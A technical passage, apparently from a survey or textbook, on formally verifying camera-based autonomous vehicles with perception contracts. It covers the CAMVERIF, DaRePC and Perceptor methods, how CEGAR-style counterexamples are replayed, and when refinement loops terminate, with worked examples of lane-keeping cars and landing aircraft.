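No learned image model is necessary when the vehicle's surroundings are available as a computer-graphics scene, because the geometry determines the image at every position. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues use this in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* to verify a drone that follows a road. They divide space into regions within which the camera records the same image, so the network gives the same command throughout each region. To save work, their algorithm merges regions with the same command. If a merged region leads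 to a collision, the algorithm traces it backwards to check whether any real starting point leads to it.

CAMVERIF, a later tool, extends this refinement from counterexamples. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, describes how it computes an "interval image" for a region, giving a range of possible colours for every pixel. A verifier then determines which commands (left, straight or right) the neural network could give for images in that range. CAMVERIF follows each command and builds a tree of possible paths.

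When a path hits an obstacle, CAMVERIF takes the part of the region that would collide and moves it back along the path to the last point where several commands were possible. It then computes a new interval image for this smaller region. If the network cannot give the command that leads to the collision, the counterexample is spurious. If several commands remain possible, CAMVERIF divides the region further and, if necessary, uses regions with identical images. Habeeb and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates with the correct answer.

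In practice it can still run out of time. Only two of the 28 test cases that CAMVERIF decided involved spurious collisions. In one of them, ruling out three such collisions took 240 pieces and about three hours. The earlier tool, AIRVERIF, solved the same small scene in about two minutes but did not solve most of the larger scenes. CAMVERIF left five other cases, with a target 25.5 metres away, undecided after 20 hours, and four of those had produced spurious collisions.

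In most cases the initial regions were cubes only one centimetre wide. The scene is also static, and the camera always faces the same way. Within these limits the model matches the simulated camera exactly, but the simulated scene may differ from the real place. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests of another system in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, and 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

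### What speaks for each change

Changing the controller can remove a real failure without giving up any states or environments. The one-dimensional car, for example, could leave R at a glare limit of 0.25. Reducing the steering gain from 0.5 doesn't help, because the bound on the offset converges to the same value for every gain up to 1. The car does stay within 0.8 metres of the lane centre if the controller does nothing when the estimate is within 0.32 metres of the centre. An estimate beyond 0.32 metres on the wrong side is then possible only when the car is less than 0.634 metres from the centre, and the resulting step takes the car to at most 0.794 metres.

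The drawback is that the car no longer corrects small offsets. Nothing pushes this car sideways, so a controller that never steered would also be safe. A refinement loop that changes the controller therefore needs a requirement, such as the 4-second limit in the lane-keeping study, that rules out such controllers. A new controller may also visit states that the old data hardly cover, and any proof for the old controller no longer applies.

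Refitting the perception model does not change the vehicle. It is the right response when the model allows errors that the perception module never makes, or omits errors the module does make. Data from unsafe runs alone are a poor basis for a contract, because they omit errors that were harmless under the old controller but might cause harm under a new one.

Splitting states leaves the vehicle and perception model unchanged, so it can weaken the claim only if the engineer then drops some of the pieces. It works best when the outcome depends on the initial state, or when a wide cell makes the bounds loose. Halving a four-dimensional cell in every dimension produces 16 pieces. Splitting one dimension at a time avoids much of this growth in the number of pieces, but it still left more than half of the braking car's initial set undecided.

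## Deciding what a counterexample means and what to change

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure, and a new controller, a refitted contract and a finer split of the states each fix a different cause. When the landing aircraft's computed reachable set leaves R, the camera may be unreliable in that light, the contract may permit errors that the camera never causes, or the computation may overestimate the reachable set. An engineer who guesses wrong may give up light conditions in which the aircraft would have landed safely, or retrain a network that was accurate enough. Replaying the counterexample with the real perception module narrows down the cause.

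### Replaying a counterexample

The replay consists of four tests, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Use exact estimates.** Give the controller the true state instead of the module's estimates, and start from the initial states in the counterexample. If the vehicle still leaves R, the fault lies in the controller, the dynamics or the requirement, and no contract can repair it.
2. **Search for a run in the model.** Let an optimiser choose an initial state and, at each step, an estimate from M(x), with the aim of driving the vehicle out of R. This takes no images. A check based on an invariant can skip this test, because the solver already returns a specific state and estimate.
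3. **Take images at the states in that run.** Render or record them in the covered environments, run the module on them, and see whether its estimates do as much harm as those in the counterexample.
4. **Run the real loop.** Start the vehicle where the run started, in the environments that produced the worst estimates, and see whether it leaves R.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) also begin with exact estimates, so they can fix faults in the controller and dynamics before considering perception.

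The search for a run is necessary because a computed reachable set can leave R even when no run does. Tools store these sets as simple shapes such as boxes. Suppose an aircraft can be 5 metres too high or 5 metres too far left, but never both. The smallest box around its possible positions includes the corner where it is both too high and too far left. The next step of the computation starts from that corner too, so the boxes can grow until they leave R.

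The test with images can start from the earlier counterexample for the lane-keeping car. The car is 1.1 metres left of the centre and points 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) back towards it, and the estimate is 0.4 metres and 0.30 radians. LaneNet will almost never output exactly those two numbers, so the engineer should look for any estimate that breaks the invariant in that state. V rises whenever the controller steers more than about 8 degrees to the left. For this to happen, LaneNet must estimate a heading of at least 18 degrees if its offset is correct, or a position at least 6 centimetres right of the centre line if its heading is correct. The engineer therefore renders views from that state and its neighbours, passes LaneNet's estimates to the controller, and counts the commands that steer more than 8 degrees to the left.

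If 300 randomly chosen images produce no such command, the true share may still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues collected about 30,000 estimates from 30 test landings, or 1,000 per landing, so a 1% rate would mean ten bad estimates per landing. Searching for the worst conditions finds rare errors sooner than random sampling. Astorga and colleagues suggest using an image generator to search for views on which the module breaks a finished contract.

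A bad estimate does not always lead to a violation. In the lane-keeping counterexample, V rises by only about 0.01, and the car is still almost 0.9 metres from the edge of its lane. Only a longer run shows whether later estimates bring the car back.

The bad estimates in a counterexample may also never occur in the same run. A contract limits the estimate at each step separately, so a counterexample can combine an error from low sun at one step with an error from fog at the next. If conditions stay constant during a run, the engineer can divide the environments into groups and fit and check a separate contract for each. The safety claim still includes every environment, but it no longer covers runs in which conditions change from one group to another.

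Rendered images add their own uncertainty. In the track tests that Habeeb and colleagues cite, more than a third of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were safe on the track.

### Five causes and the changes that fit them

If the vehicle is safe with exact estimates, the other three tests usually point to one of five causes.

| Cause | Sign | Change that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is bad in those conditions | The real loop leaves R, and the module's errors are much larger than in the nominal environment | Improve the module, or drop those environments or initial states |
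| The contract's shape is too loose | A run in the model leaves R, but the module's estimates at those states are much better than the ones in the run | Refit the contract on a smaller state region, with a radius that follows the data more closely, or separately for groups of environments |
| The reachable set is too wide | The optimiser finds no run in the model that leaves R | Split the initial states, or compute tighter sets |
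| The invariant is too strict | The module's estimates break the invariant, but longer runs from that state stay well inside R | Relax the invariant, or search for another |
| The controller tolerates too little error | The real loop leaves R although the module's errors are no larger than in the nominal environment | Redesign the controller |

Bad perception and a controller that tolerates too little perception error are easy to confuse, because the real system fails in both cases. For the landing study's counterexample, the controller's slow altitude correction is a likely cause. Repeating the 30 failed simulations with exact estimates in place of the camera's would show whether the camera contributed.

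It also helps to know how much error the controller can tolerate in each state. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed this for an aircraft that follows a taxiway centre line, using only the controller and the dynamics. In their coarsest model, the offset and the heading each fall into one of three ranges, so there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is near the centre line and roughly parallel to it, the controller can tolerate all nine. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right, the controller can tolerate only the three estimates that make it turn left. One is correct, one gets only the position wrong by placing the aircraft near the line, and one gets only the heading wrong by treating the aircraft as roughly parallel to the line.

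Of the seven states the aircraft can reach in this model, one tolerates all nine estimates, four tolerate six and two tolerate three. If some state tolerated only the exact estimate, the engineer should change the controller before concluding that the camera is at fault. If a state tolerated no estimate, no perception module could keep the aircraft safe there. The calculation also works for finer models, and took 82 seconds for one with 303 possible estimates.

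This aircraft is safe with exact estimates, so its remaining failures involve the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and calculated the probability that, during a run, it produces at least one output the aircraft cannot tolerate. That probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, for both a more and a less accurate version of the network. A better network would delay the first such output, and a more tolerant controller would make fewer outputs dangerous.

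An invariant can also be too large. The solver may then return a counterexample state that satisfies the invariant but that the vehicle never reaches from its initial states. If simulated runs never come near that state, the engineer should look for a smaller invariant before changing the contract.

### How CEGAR replays a counterexample

CEGAR also uses a replay, but its result is definite. Clarke and colleagues illustrate it with a 12-state program. The coarse model combines the states into four groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. It permits a step from one group to another if at least one state in the first has a step to a state in the second. Suppose the counterexample is a path through the four groups in order.

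The replay starts with all the initial states in the first group (1, 2 and 3) and computes every state they can reach in the second (4, 5 and 6). From those, the program can reach only state 9 in the third group, and state 9 has no step into the fourth, so the counterexample is spurious. The coarse model permitted it because state 7, which is also in the third group, has a step into the fourth, although the program never reaches state 7. CEGAR then puts states 7 and 9 into different groups and repeats the check.

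The replay follows all the concrete states at once, so an empty set proves that no run of the program takes this path. The same calculation isn't possible for a vehicle with a camera. Its controller and dynamics are known, but its next state also depends on o(x, e), which the engineer can only evaluate on individual images.

| Step | CEGAR | Perception contract loop |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model | Combines the states of a known program, so the model covers everything the program can do | Fits M to sampled estimates, so M covers a measured share of what the module does |
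| Check the model | A proof holds for the program | A proof holds for the vehicle as long as the module obeys M |
| Replay the counterexample | Computes every state that the program can reach along the path | Runs the module on some of the possible images |
| If the failure is real | Reports it and stops | Can report it, change the vehicle, or drop states or environments |
| If the failure does not occur | Has proved the counterexample spurious, and refines the model | Has not proved it spurious, and needs a change that is safe either way |

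CEGAR leaves the property unchanged while searching for either a proof or a real violation. With three refinements, Clarke and colleagues found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor. A designer would normally fix such a bug, whereas a perception contract loop may exclude the conditions in which the failure occurs.

### What a sampled replay can prove

CEGAR's exact replay requires a program with a manageable, finite set of states. When a vehicle's position and heading vary continuously, tools can usually only approximate the states along a path. In 2003, two groups adapted CEGAR to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, but used opposite approximations for the replay.

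Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, replay counterexamples using overapproximated sets of states. In their example, a car drives along a road with a border on each side and a canal beyond the left border. When the car enters a border, the controller turns it back at a fixed rate. The coarse model includes the modes but not the car's motion, so it lets the car go from the road to the left border and then into the canal.

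The replay first uses a fast method to search for the trajectory that comes closest to the next mode. Some trajectories reach the border, so a slower method computes the positions and headings the car can have there. The fast method then finds that no trajectory from those states reaches the canal. In the model's units, a car that enters the border at 45 degrees drifts only 0.75 further out before it is parallel to the road, and the canal begins at 1.

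These sets contain every state the car can reach, so if one is empty, the counterexample is spurious. They may also contain states the car cannot reach, so a nonempty set doesn't show that the counterexample is real. If even tight sets cannot rule out a spurious counterexample, the margin between the reachable states and the forbidden ones must be very small. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues advise redesigning the system for a wider margin in that case. The same advice applies if no replay reproduces a perception failure and no tighter fit or computation removes it.

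In *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, Alur, Dang and Ivančić replay a counterexample using sets that may leave out some reachable states. If such a set reaches the forbidden states, the failure is real. If the set becomes empty along the way, the failure may still be real, but they treat it as spurious and refine the model. Treating a real failure as spurious only delays its discovery, because their main search uses sets that include every reachable state and possibly more. The refined model still contains everything the real system can do, so a later round can still find the failure.

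Sampled images also show only some of the estimates the module can produce. If a replay reproduces the violation, the counterexample is real, at least in the simulator. If it doesn't, the engineer can still refine, as Alur and colleagues do, but only with a change that keeps all the module's real estimates inside the contract. Splitting the initial states is safe because it doesn't change M. Refitting M is reasonable if the engineer first collects more data around the failing states. Deleting estimates from M just because no image produced them is dangerous. If the module does produce them in rare conditions, the next check may pass even though the vehicle can still fail.

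Alur and colleagues also have a quick test that checks neighbouring steps of the counterexample without following the whole path from the start, and it often reveals a spurious counterexample early. Testing images at individual states before running the real loop saves effort in the same way.

### Which changes keep the claim

Splitting the initial states resembles refinement in CEGAR. The original claim still holds if every piece passes, so splitting after a wrong diagnosis only wastes computing time.

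Removing environments or initial states resembles inferring a precondition, which is a condition on a program's inputs that ensures the program works. For a function that divides 1 by its argument, the precondition is that the argument is not zero. In the landing study, the precondition is that the light and the sun angle are in the certified set. Such a condition is useful to an operator, but each unnecessary removal makes it stricter. DaRePC never restores a removed environment, so a wrong diagnosis permanently weakens the claim.

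DaRePC splits states and removes environments in the same step, without first replaying the failure. Li and colleagues simulated the removed environments only after the loop had ended, and three of the 30 runs in those environments stayed in R.

Replaying thirty landings before each shrink would take about 30,000 images, fewer than the 40,000 needed for the refit that follows every shrink. If some of the landings leave R, the engineer can drop the environments where that happened instead of the ones with the largest perception errors. If none do, it makes sense to first split the initial states or refit over a smaller state region, and to shrink the set of environments only if that fails.

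DaRePC also shrinks the environments for all initial states at once, even if only one group failed. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues instead change only the part of the model that the counterexample passes through. A local version of DaRePC would record the contract and environments with which each group of initial states passed. The certified region might then include all daylight for starts close to the reference path, but only bright light for starts further away. Each group would keep the contract that proved it safe, so the final contract would not need to cover groups that passed earlier.

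Perceptor's negative examples follow CEGIS. Perceptor labels a pair negative without checking whether LaneNet could produce that estimate. This doesn't affect correctness, because a correct contract has to exclude the pair either way. But it matters for conformance, because if LaneNet does produce such estimates, further rounds only lead to a contract that LaneNet violates.

The recorded data protect against this only where they contain such an estimate. An engineer could add a replay step that takes images at the state in each new negative pair and runs LaneNet on them. Pairs whose estimates are close to recorded ones should get the most images, because LaneNet is more likely to produce similar estimates. If LaneNet's output breaks the invariant at that state, refinement can stop for that region, and the engineer can change the invariant, the controller or LaneNet.

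Assume-guarantee reasoning has long been able to correct a contract in both directions. It proves a two-component system safe using an assumption about the second component. One check shows that the first component is safe whenever the second satisfies the assumption, and another shows that the second does satisfy it. For a perception contract, these checks are correctness and conformance. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) uses a learner to find the assumption. If the first component is unsafe under the proposed assumption, the learner strengthens the assumption. If the second component breaks the assumption, the method replays that behaviour on the first component. If this causes a safety violation, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the assumption was too strong and the learner weakens it.

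Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, instead build the assumption as a coarse model of the partner and refine that model. LearnContract also starts from the partner, fitting M to the perception module's behaviour. But their coarse model is conservative: it includes everything the partner can do, whereas M is only guaranteed, with high confidence, to contain a chosen share of the module's estimates.

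Perceptor learns its contract from examples, as Cobleigh and colleagues do, but its loop has no step that weakens a contract, because it collects all its positive examples at the start. An engineer can add that step by using new images. If an estimate from a new image lies outside the contract but preserves the invariant, the contract was too strong, and the pair of state and estimate becomes a positive example for the next tree. If the estimate breaks the invariant, the failure is real, and the engineer can run the closed loop from that state to see whether the car leaves its lane.

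## Knowing whether the loop will stop

A refinement loop that needs two more rounds looks much like one that will never finish. In both, the checks keep failing even as each new contract gets a little tighter. Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC stops under certain assumptions, some of which an engineer can test in advance. Astorga and colleagues offer no such theorem for Perceptor, but the theory of inductive synthesis explains why its loop could run forever and how to prevent that.

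### What the completeness theorem assumes

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always ends with either a contract that proves the system safe or a real counterexample, given these assumptions:

- The contract M conforms fully, not just for a set share of the module's estimates.
- The contracts converge. As the covered environments shrink to the nominal environment, M(x) shrinks to the single estimate that the module produces there. This holds for each state x separately, so convergence may be faster in some states than in others.
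- The reachable sets converge. As the initial states shrink to one state and the environments to the nominal one, the computed sets shrink to the single trajectory that the real system follows.
- Repeated splitting makes the sets of initial states arbitrarily small, and repeated shrinking leaves only the nominal environment.
- The system satisfies or violates R robustly. It satisfies R robustly if, at every time in every run, all states within some distance ε > 0 of the current state are also in R. It violates R robustly if some run in the nominal environment reaches a state for which all states within some ε are outside R.

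Robustness rules out runs that only touch the edge of R. The computed set around such a run always extends slightly past the edge, so the check never passes. Part of the set also stays inside R, so DaRePC never reports a counterexample.

### The four cases of the proof

It follows from the convergence assumptions that, for any ε, enough splits and shrinks bring the computed reachable sets within ε of the real trajectory. The proof then covers four cases:

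1. **A robust violation exists in the nominal environment.** At some time, a run is in a state whose neighbours within ε are all outside R. Once the computed set around that run is small enough, it lies wholly outside R at that time, and DaRePC returns a counterexample.
2. **DaRePC returns a counterexample.** The computed set lies wholly outside R at some time. Because the contract conforms, the real state is in that set, so the violation is real.
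3. **No violation exists in the nominal environment.** Every run stays in R with some room to spare. Once the computed sets fit into that room, every check passes.
4. **DaRePC returns a contract.** Every set of initial states has passed its check. Because the contract conforms, the real system stays in R too. (This also requires the sets that passed early to pass with the final contract, as they do if each new contract lies inside the old one.)

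Convergence and robustness make the loop stop. Conformance determines whether its answer is right, so a contract that contains only 90% of the estimates can make the answer less reliable without keeping the loop from stopping.

In the third case, the splitting eventually ends, though some initial states may need many more splits than others. If it never ended, there would be an endless sequence of failing pieces, each inside the one before, closing in on a single initial state. The environments would shrink at the same time, so the computed sets would converge to the run from that state. But that run is robustly safe, so a small enough piece around that state must pass, which is a contradiction.

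If X₀ contains both safe and unsafe initial states, a borderline state usually lies between them, whose run just touches the edge of R. DaRePC can never decide the pieces around that state. It still stops if it processes pieces in the order they joined the queue, because it eventually reaches a small piece around a robustly unsafe state. If it always took the newest piece first, it could keep splitting around the borderline state forever.

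### When the contracts do not converge

LearnContract fits the centre of M(x) by regression, using a type of function that the engineer chooses. If no function of that type can approximate the module's output well, an error remains however small the environment becomes.

Suppose the one-dimensional car's module reports x + 0.1 sin(20x) in the nominal environment, and the engineer fits a straight line over |x| ≤ 1. The best line is almost exactly x, so the module's output differs from it by up to about 0.1 metres. The radius that contains 90% of the samples is close to 0.1, and dropping environments doesn't reduce it.

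Let the car start within 5 centimetres of the lane centre, and let R be |x| ≤ 0.08. With a radius of 0.1, the bound on the offset is 0.075 after one step and 0.0875 after two, so the check fails in every round. The computed interval always contains the lane centre, so DaRePC never reports a counterexample. The real car is within 2 centimetres of the centre after one step and stays there. Fitting the line over |x| ≤ 0.08 instead gives a slope of about 2.5 and a largest error of 2.3 centimetres, and the check passes. A more flexible regression function would also work.

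The convergence assumption also fails for a module whose estimates depend on earlier images as well as the current one, like the racing drone's. DaRePC still finished on the drone. Convergence guarantees that the loop will stop, but the loop can also stop without it, since the contract only has to become tight enough for R.

### Long runs and shrinking margins

The definition of robustness allows a different ε at each time. This is harmless for a manoeuvre that ends, because the smallest of finitely many positive values is still positive. A simulated landing, for example, has about 1,000 steps. On an unbounded horizon, ε can approach zero.

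For example, suppose the one-dimensional car's module always reports an offset 0.8 metres too low in the nominal environment. Starting from 0.5, the car moves to 0.65, 0.725 and 0.7625, approaching 0.8 without reaching it. If R is |x| ≤ 0.8, the car satisfies R robustly under the definition. But even with a contract radius of 1 millimetre, the computed interval crosses 0.8 at the ninth step. A smaller radius only delays this crossing, so the loop never stops.

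An unbounded horizon therefore needs one margin that holds at all times, and computed sets that always stay within that margin of the real run. The car's steering helps because it halves old deviations at every step, which keeps their total bounded. If old deviations persisted, a radius of 1 millimetre would add half a millimetre per step, and an interval that started at 0.5 metres would reach 0.8 metres after 600 steps.

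Research on hybrid systems has found a similar difference between finding violations and proving safety. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) shows that a proof procedure can establish every true statement of a certain robust kind about which states a system can reach, with no limit on time. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) gives a procedure that decides robust safety properties of differential equations, but only for properties defined up to a fixed time T. A search can find a violation because it happens at a particular time, but proving safety at all times needs a different argument, such as an inductive invariant or a Lyapunov function.

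Li and colleagues state that DaReLPC, which uses a Lyapunov function V, is complete if the system is stable in the nominal environment. However, a poorly chosen V or an overly coarse grid can make the check fail even in that environment, and DaReLPC then shrinks the environments forever.

### A certified region too small to use

The completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that the certified environments will be of any particular size. They only have to include the nominal one.

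In the one-dimensional glare example, a single radius fitted over |x| ≤ 1 was r = 0.6 + 2ē, where ē is the glare limit. The check passes once r is no larger than the permitted offset. If R were |x| ≤ 0.605, the loop would succeed after halving the glare limit nine times, from 1 to about 0.002. The result would be valid but would cover only 0.2% of the glare range, although the car can handle glare up to about 0.08. If R were |x| ≤ 0.55, the loop would never stop, because r never falls below 0.6, even though the car would still be safe in glare up to 0.065.

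These two requirements differ by only 5.5 centimetres, and the early rounds look the same for both. An engineer who sees the radius fall from 2.6 to 1.6 to 1.1 cannot tell from the failed checks alone whether the loop will stop.

### What the landing data show about convergence

Li and colleagues tested whether their contracts converged on the landing system. They collected 80,000 samples in advance, set a conformance target of 85%, and fitted one contract before any shrinking, one after three shrinks and one after six.

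| Shrinks | Samples left | Samples inside the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 85.9% |
| 3 | 71,215 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 62,638 | 89.1% |

The original contract, the contract after three shrinks and the contract after six each contained at least 85.8% of their samples, the share required to reach the 85% target with 99.9% confidence. The contract after six shrinks lay inside the one after three, which lay inside the original. All three contained the module's estimate in the nominal environment.

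This is good evidence that the first six shrinks tightened the contracts, but weak evidence about the limit, because nested sets can converge to something larger than a single point. The contracts for the car with glare are also nested and contain the correct estimate, but their radius converges to 0.6. Six shrinks also left 78% of the samples. At that rate, it would take about 113 shrinks to get down to 1%.

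Reusing the same samples for every fit made nesting more likely than drawing new ones each time would have. The rising share of samples inside the contract is also a reason for caution, because a contract that contains 89.1% of them when 85.8% would be enough is wider than its target requires. The fitted radius may therefore have fallen more slowly than the errors did.

The radii would give more information about the limit. For the car with glare, the radius drops by 1.0 and then by 0.5 over the first three fits. If the drops keep halving, the remaining ones will add up to 0.5 and the radius will approach 0.6.

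### Why decision trees can go on forever

Perceptor's loop changes only the contract, so it needs a different analysis. Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, study CEGIS loops, of which Perceptor's is one. They require three things:

- The learner's candidate agrees with all the examples so far.
- Each counterexample rules out the current candidate.
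- No counterexample rules out a correct solution.

Perceptor meets these conditions, apart from numerical errors. Its tree classifies every example correctly, and each new negative pair is one that the tree permits but no correct contract may, so Perceptor never proposes the same contract twice. The loop would therefore have to end if there were only finitely many possible contracts, but there are infinitely many trees because their tests compare real numbers with real-valued thresholds.

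A contract with a single threshold shows how the loop can go on forever. Suppose errors up to 0.8 metres preserve the invariant, the largest recorded error is 0.5, and the first contract permits errors below 2 metres. Suppose also that the solver always returns the error halfway between 0.8 and the threshold, so the first counterexample is 1.4. If the learner moves the threshold to each counterexample, the next ones are 1.1, 0.95 and 0.875. Each contract is tighter than the last, but the threshold never reaches 0.8.

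The learner can avoid this by placing the threshold midway between the largest safe example and the smallest dangerous one. After the counterexample at 1.4, the threshold is 0.95. The next counterexample, at 0.875, lowers it to about 0.69, and the solver accepts the contract. Astorga and colleagues modified their tree learner to increase such margins. With several variables, larger margins still do not limit the number of rounds, because the learner builds a new tree each time, which may split on other variables and permit pairs very close to an old counterexample.

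### How to guarantee an end

Rounding the thresholds is the simplest way to guarantee that the loop stops. Suppose the contract tests only the offset error and the heading error, and rounding divides each into 20 intervals. This gives a grid of 400 cells, and every tree permits or excludes each cell as a whole. Each counterexample therefore excludes its cell for good, so the loop ends after at most 400 counterexamples. With four such variables, the limit is 160,000. Both limits are far above the 141 rounds that Perceptor's slowest region took.

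Rounding can put a recorded safe pair and a dangerous one in the same cell, in which case no tree on this grid can separate them. The learner can detect this contradiction, and the engineer can then use a finer grid in that cell.

A minimum margin can guarantee that the loop stops, even without rounding. If the learner excludes everything within a distance m of each counterexample, every later counterexample must be at least m away from it, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many points spaced that far apart. The learner can exclude this much only if every recorded safe pair is more than m away from every dangerous one.

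*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* also guarantees termination for finite classes but not for infinite ones. For a finite class with one correct answer, it shows that the loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension, the number of well-chosen examples sufficient to single out any member of the class. For a threshold on a grid of 20 intervals, two examples are enough, one on each side of the threshold. If the solver returns less helpful examples, the loop may need up to 20. Perceptor can finish with fewer examples than the teaching dimension because it accepts any correct contract.

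Jha and Seshia, who developed this theory, show that asking the solver for the smallest counterexample doesn't enlarge the set of problems that such loops can solve. They leave open whether it makes the loops faster.

Another method keeps an infinite class but orders its members by complexity, with only finitely many simpler than any given one. The learner always proposes the simplest contract that agrees with the examples. Löding and colleagues prove that this learner finds a correct contract in finite time if one exists, because it never proposes the same contract twice or one more complex than the simplest correct contract. For Perceptor, complexity could combine the size of the tree with the number of decimal places in its thresholds. Perceptor's learner may miss the simplest tree because it chooses one test at a time. If no correct contract exists, even the ordered search continues forever.

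### Leaving room for the solver's errors

Numerical errors can also stop a loop from making progress by producing false counterexamples, which teach the learner nothing. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) avoids this by searching only for counterexamples that violate the condition by at least ε. The solver's error δ′ must be smaller than ε, so every counterexample it returns is real. If it finds none, the condition holds with an error of at most ε.

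For an inductive invariant, the condition given to the solver must be stricter than the invariant by this slack. Suppose that the invariant is |x| ≤ 0.8 and ε is 1 centimetre. The engineer should require the next offset to be at most 0.79. If the solver then finds no violation of at least 1 centimetre, the next offset is at most 0.8 and the invariant holds. Requiring 0.8 would only show that the next offset is at most 0.81, and the excess could grow from step to step.

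Kong and colleagues also guarantee that their search ends. They search a whole box of possible parameter values rather than one candidate at a time, using counterexamples to cut the box down and splitting it when necessary. The search ends when no box remains or when a remaining box is within the chosen tolerance. An engineer could apply this to a contract with a fixed number of thresholds, each in a bounded range.

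CEGAR has a simpler guarantee of stopping for finite programs, because every refinement splits at least one group of states and there can't be more groups than states. The 12-state program in the previous section starts with four groups, so it allows at most eight refinements. This limit doesn't apply to a car, whose positions and headings are continuous, because an engineer can always split a range of them again.

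### When to stop a real run

Before starting DaRePC, an engineer should fit a contract to the nominal environment alone and check the loop with it, splitting the initial states. Shrinking the environment set can't produce a better contract than this one, provided that the contracts for larger sets contain it. If the check still fails on very small sets of initial states, shrinking won't help. For the car with glare and a permitted offset of 0.55, this test would have shown after one fit that shrinking couldn't help.

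The engineer should also decide in advance how small a region would still be useful. An operator might need the aircraft to land in at least half of the original light conditions. If each shrink removes about 4% of the remaining environments, as in the convergence experiment, DaRePC's region falls below half after about 17 shrinks. Stopping there limits the run to about 18 fits and 35 reachability computations. A list of conditions that the region must include is better still, because a region with half of the conditions could leave out all the dim ones. For the initial states, the engineer can set a minimum piece size and stop splitting there.

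A fixed set of samples may be too small to show that the contract meets its target. An 85% target at 99.9% confidence requires at least 154 samples, even if the contract contains every estimate in the sample.

Perceptor needs a limit on rounds. In the published experiments, the slowest successful region took up to 11 times as many rounds as the average for its group, so a limit of twice the average would have abandoned regions that did have a contract. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a language model repairs a simulation program until the program matches every sample or the loop reaches a fixed limit on repairs, five by default and 15 in some experiments. The loop keeps no record of earlier attempts, so a rejected program can return. A contract loop should keep all its counterexamples to prevent rejected contracts from returning.

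Engineers should stop some runs before they reach their limit. In DaRePC, the distance by which the reachable set extends outside R should keep falling. If it levels off above zero, the engineer should change the regression function, the state region or the controller. In Perceptor, counterexamples that lie closer and closer together, or very close to recorded safe pairs, are a warning sign. More rounds will then mostly refine the boundary between safe and dangerous estimates. Other features or a relaxed invariant may allow a less restrictive contract.

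A run that reaches its limit has found neither a proof nor a violation, so it should return a third answer. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a controller-repair loop that can return UNKNOWN, and proves that it never does so if a suitable controller exists and the search is exhaustive.

Methods differ in what they guarantee if the loop stops early. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes a loop that improves an approximate map of the safe states. The basic version guarantees safety only once it has converged, and before then it can mark additional unsafe states as safe. A more cautious version reduces the number of wrongly marked states in every round. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), the states that remain after k rounds are those from which the car stays safe for k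 steps, so stopping early still guarantees safety for a limited time.

An unfinished DaRePC run can still certify the sets of initial states that have passed, if the engineer saved the contract and environments used for each. An unfinished Perceptor run keeps its contracts for the regions it has solved. In the remaining regions, the latest tree still permits at least one estimate that breaks the invariant, so it is not yet a contract.

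## What a finished run certifies

When DaRePC finished the landing study, it returned a contract M, a set of light conditions and a proof. The proof shows that if every estimate during the approach lies in M(x), an aircraft that starts in the certified window, in one of those light conditions, stays inside the boxes that narrow towards the runway.

Li and colleagues could only test that condition by sampling. In their final sample, which was also used to produce the contract, 92.4% of the estimates met the condition. The certificate's value depends on how often estimates violate it during a landing and how those violations affect the aircraft.

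### From single estimates to whole landings

Of the 30,000 estimates that Li and colleagues collected in their 30 test landings, 29,590 lay inside the contract. The other 410 average almost 14 misses per 1,000-step landing. If misses were independent, the chance of a landing without any would be 0.9863 to the power of 1,000, or about one in a million, and the first miss would come after about 73 steps on average. Yet only one of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set.

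One possible reason is that misses cluster. Consecutive images look alike, so an error in one is likely to recur in the next, and all 410 misses could come from a single landing. In that case, the proof fully covers the other 29 landings. The misses could also be spread over most of the landings and do little harm. Under the published control law, an altitude estimate that is off by another 5 metres changes the pitch rate by only 0.005 radians per second, so one bad estimate hardly moves the aircraft. The computed sets are larger than the true ones, which leaves room for small deviations. But if the misses were spread out this way, the landings were safe because of a margin that the proof doesn't measure.

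The published totals don't show which explanation is right. Counting the landings without a single miss would.

A bound on misses per landing would also bound the failure rate, since a landing can only become unsafe after a miss. To guarantee that 95% of 1,000-step landings have no miss, however the misses cluster, the miss rate per estimate must be at most 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing single estimates takes about 60,000 independent samples without a miss. Testing whole landings supports the same guarantee after 59 landings without a miss. That takes about as many images, and they come from the states the aircraft actually visits.

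Even without the contract, the 30 safe landings are evidence of safety, but they show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 safe landings, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Unlike the tests, the proof covers every start in the window and every sequence of errors within M, including sequences too rare to appear in thousands of landings.

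### What an average can hide

Conformance is an average over a distribution of states and environments that the engineer chose. The 98.6% from the simulated landings is more relevant to a normal approach than the 92.4% from the fitting sample, but it provides little information about conformance when the aircraft has drifted away from the path.

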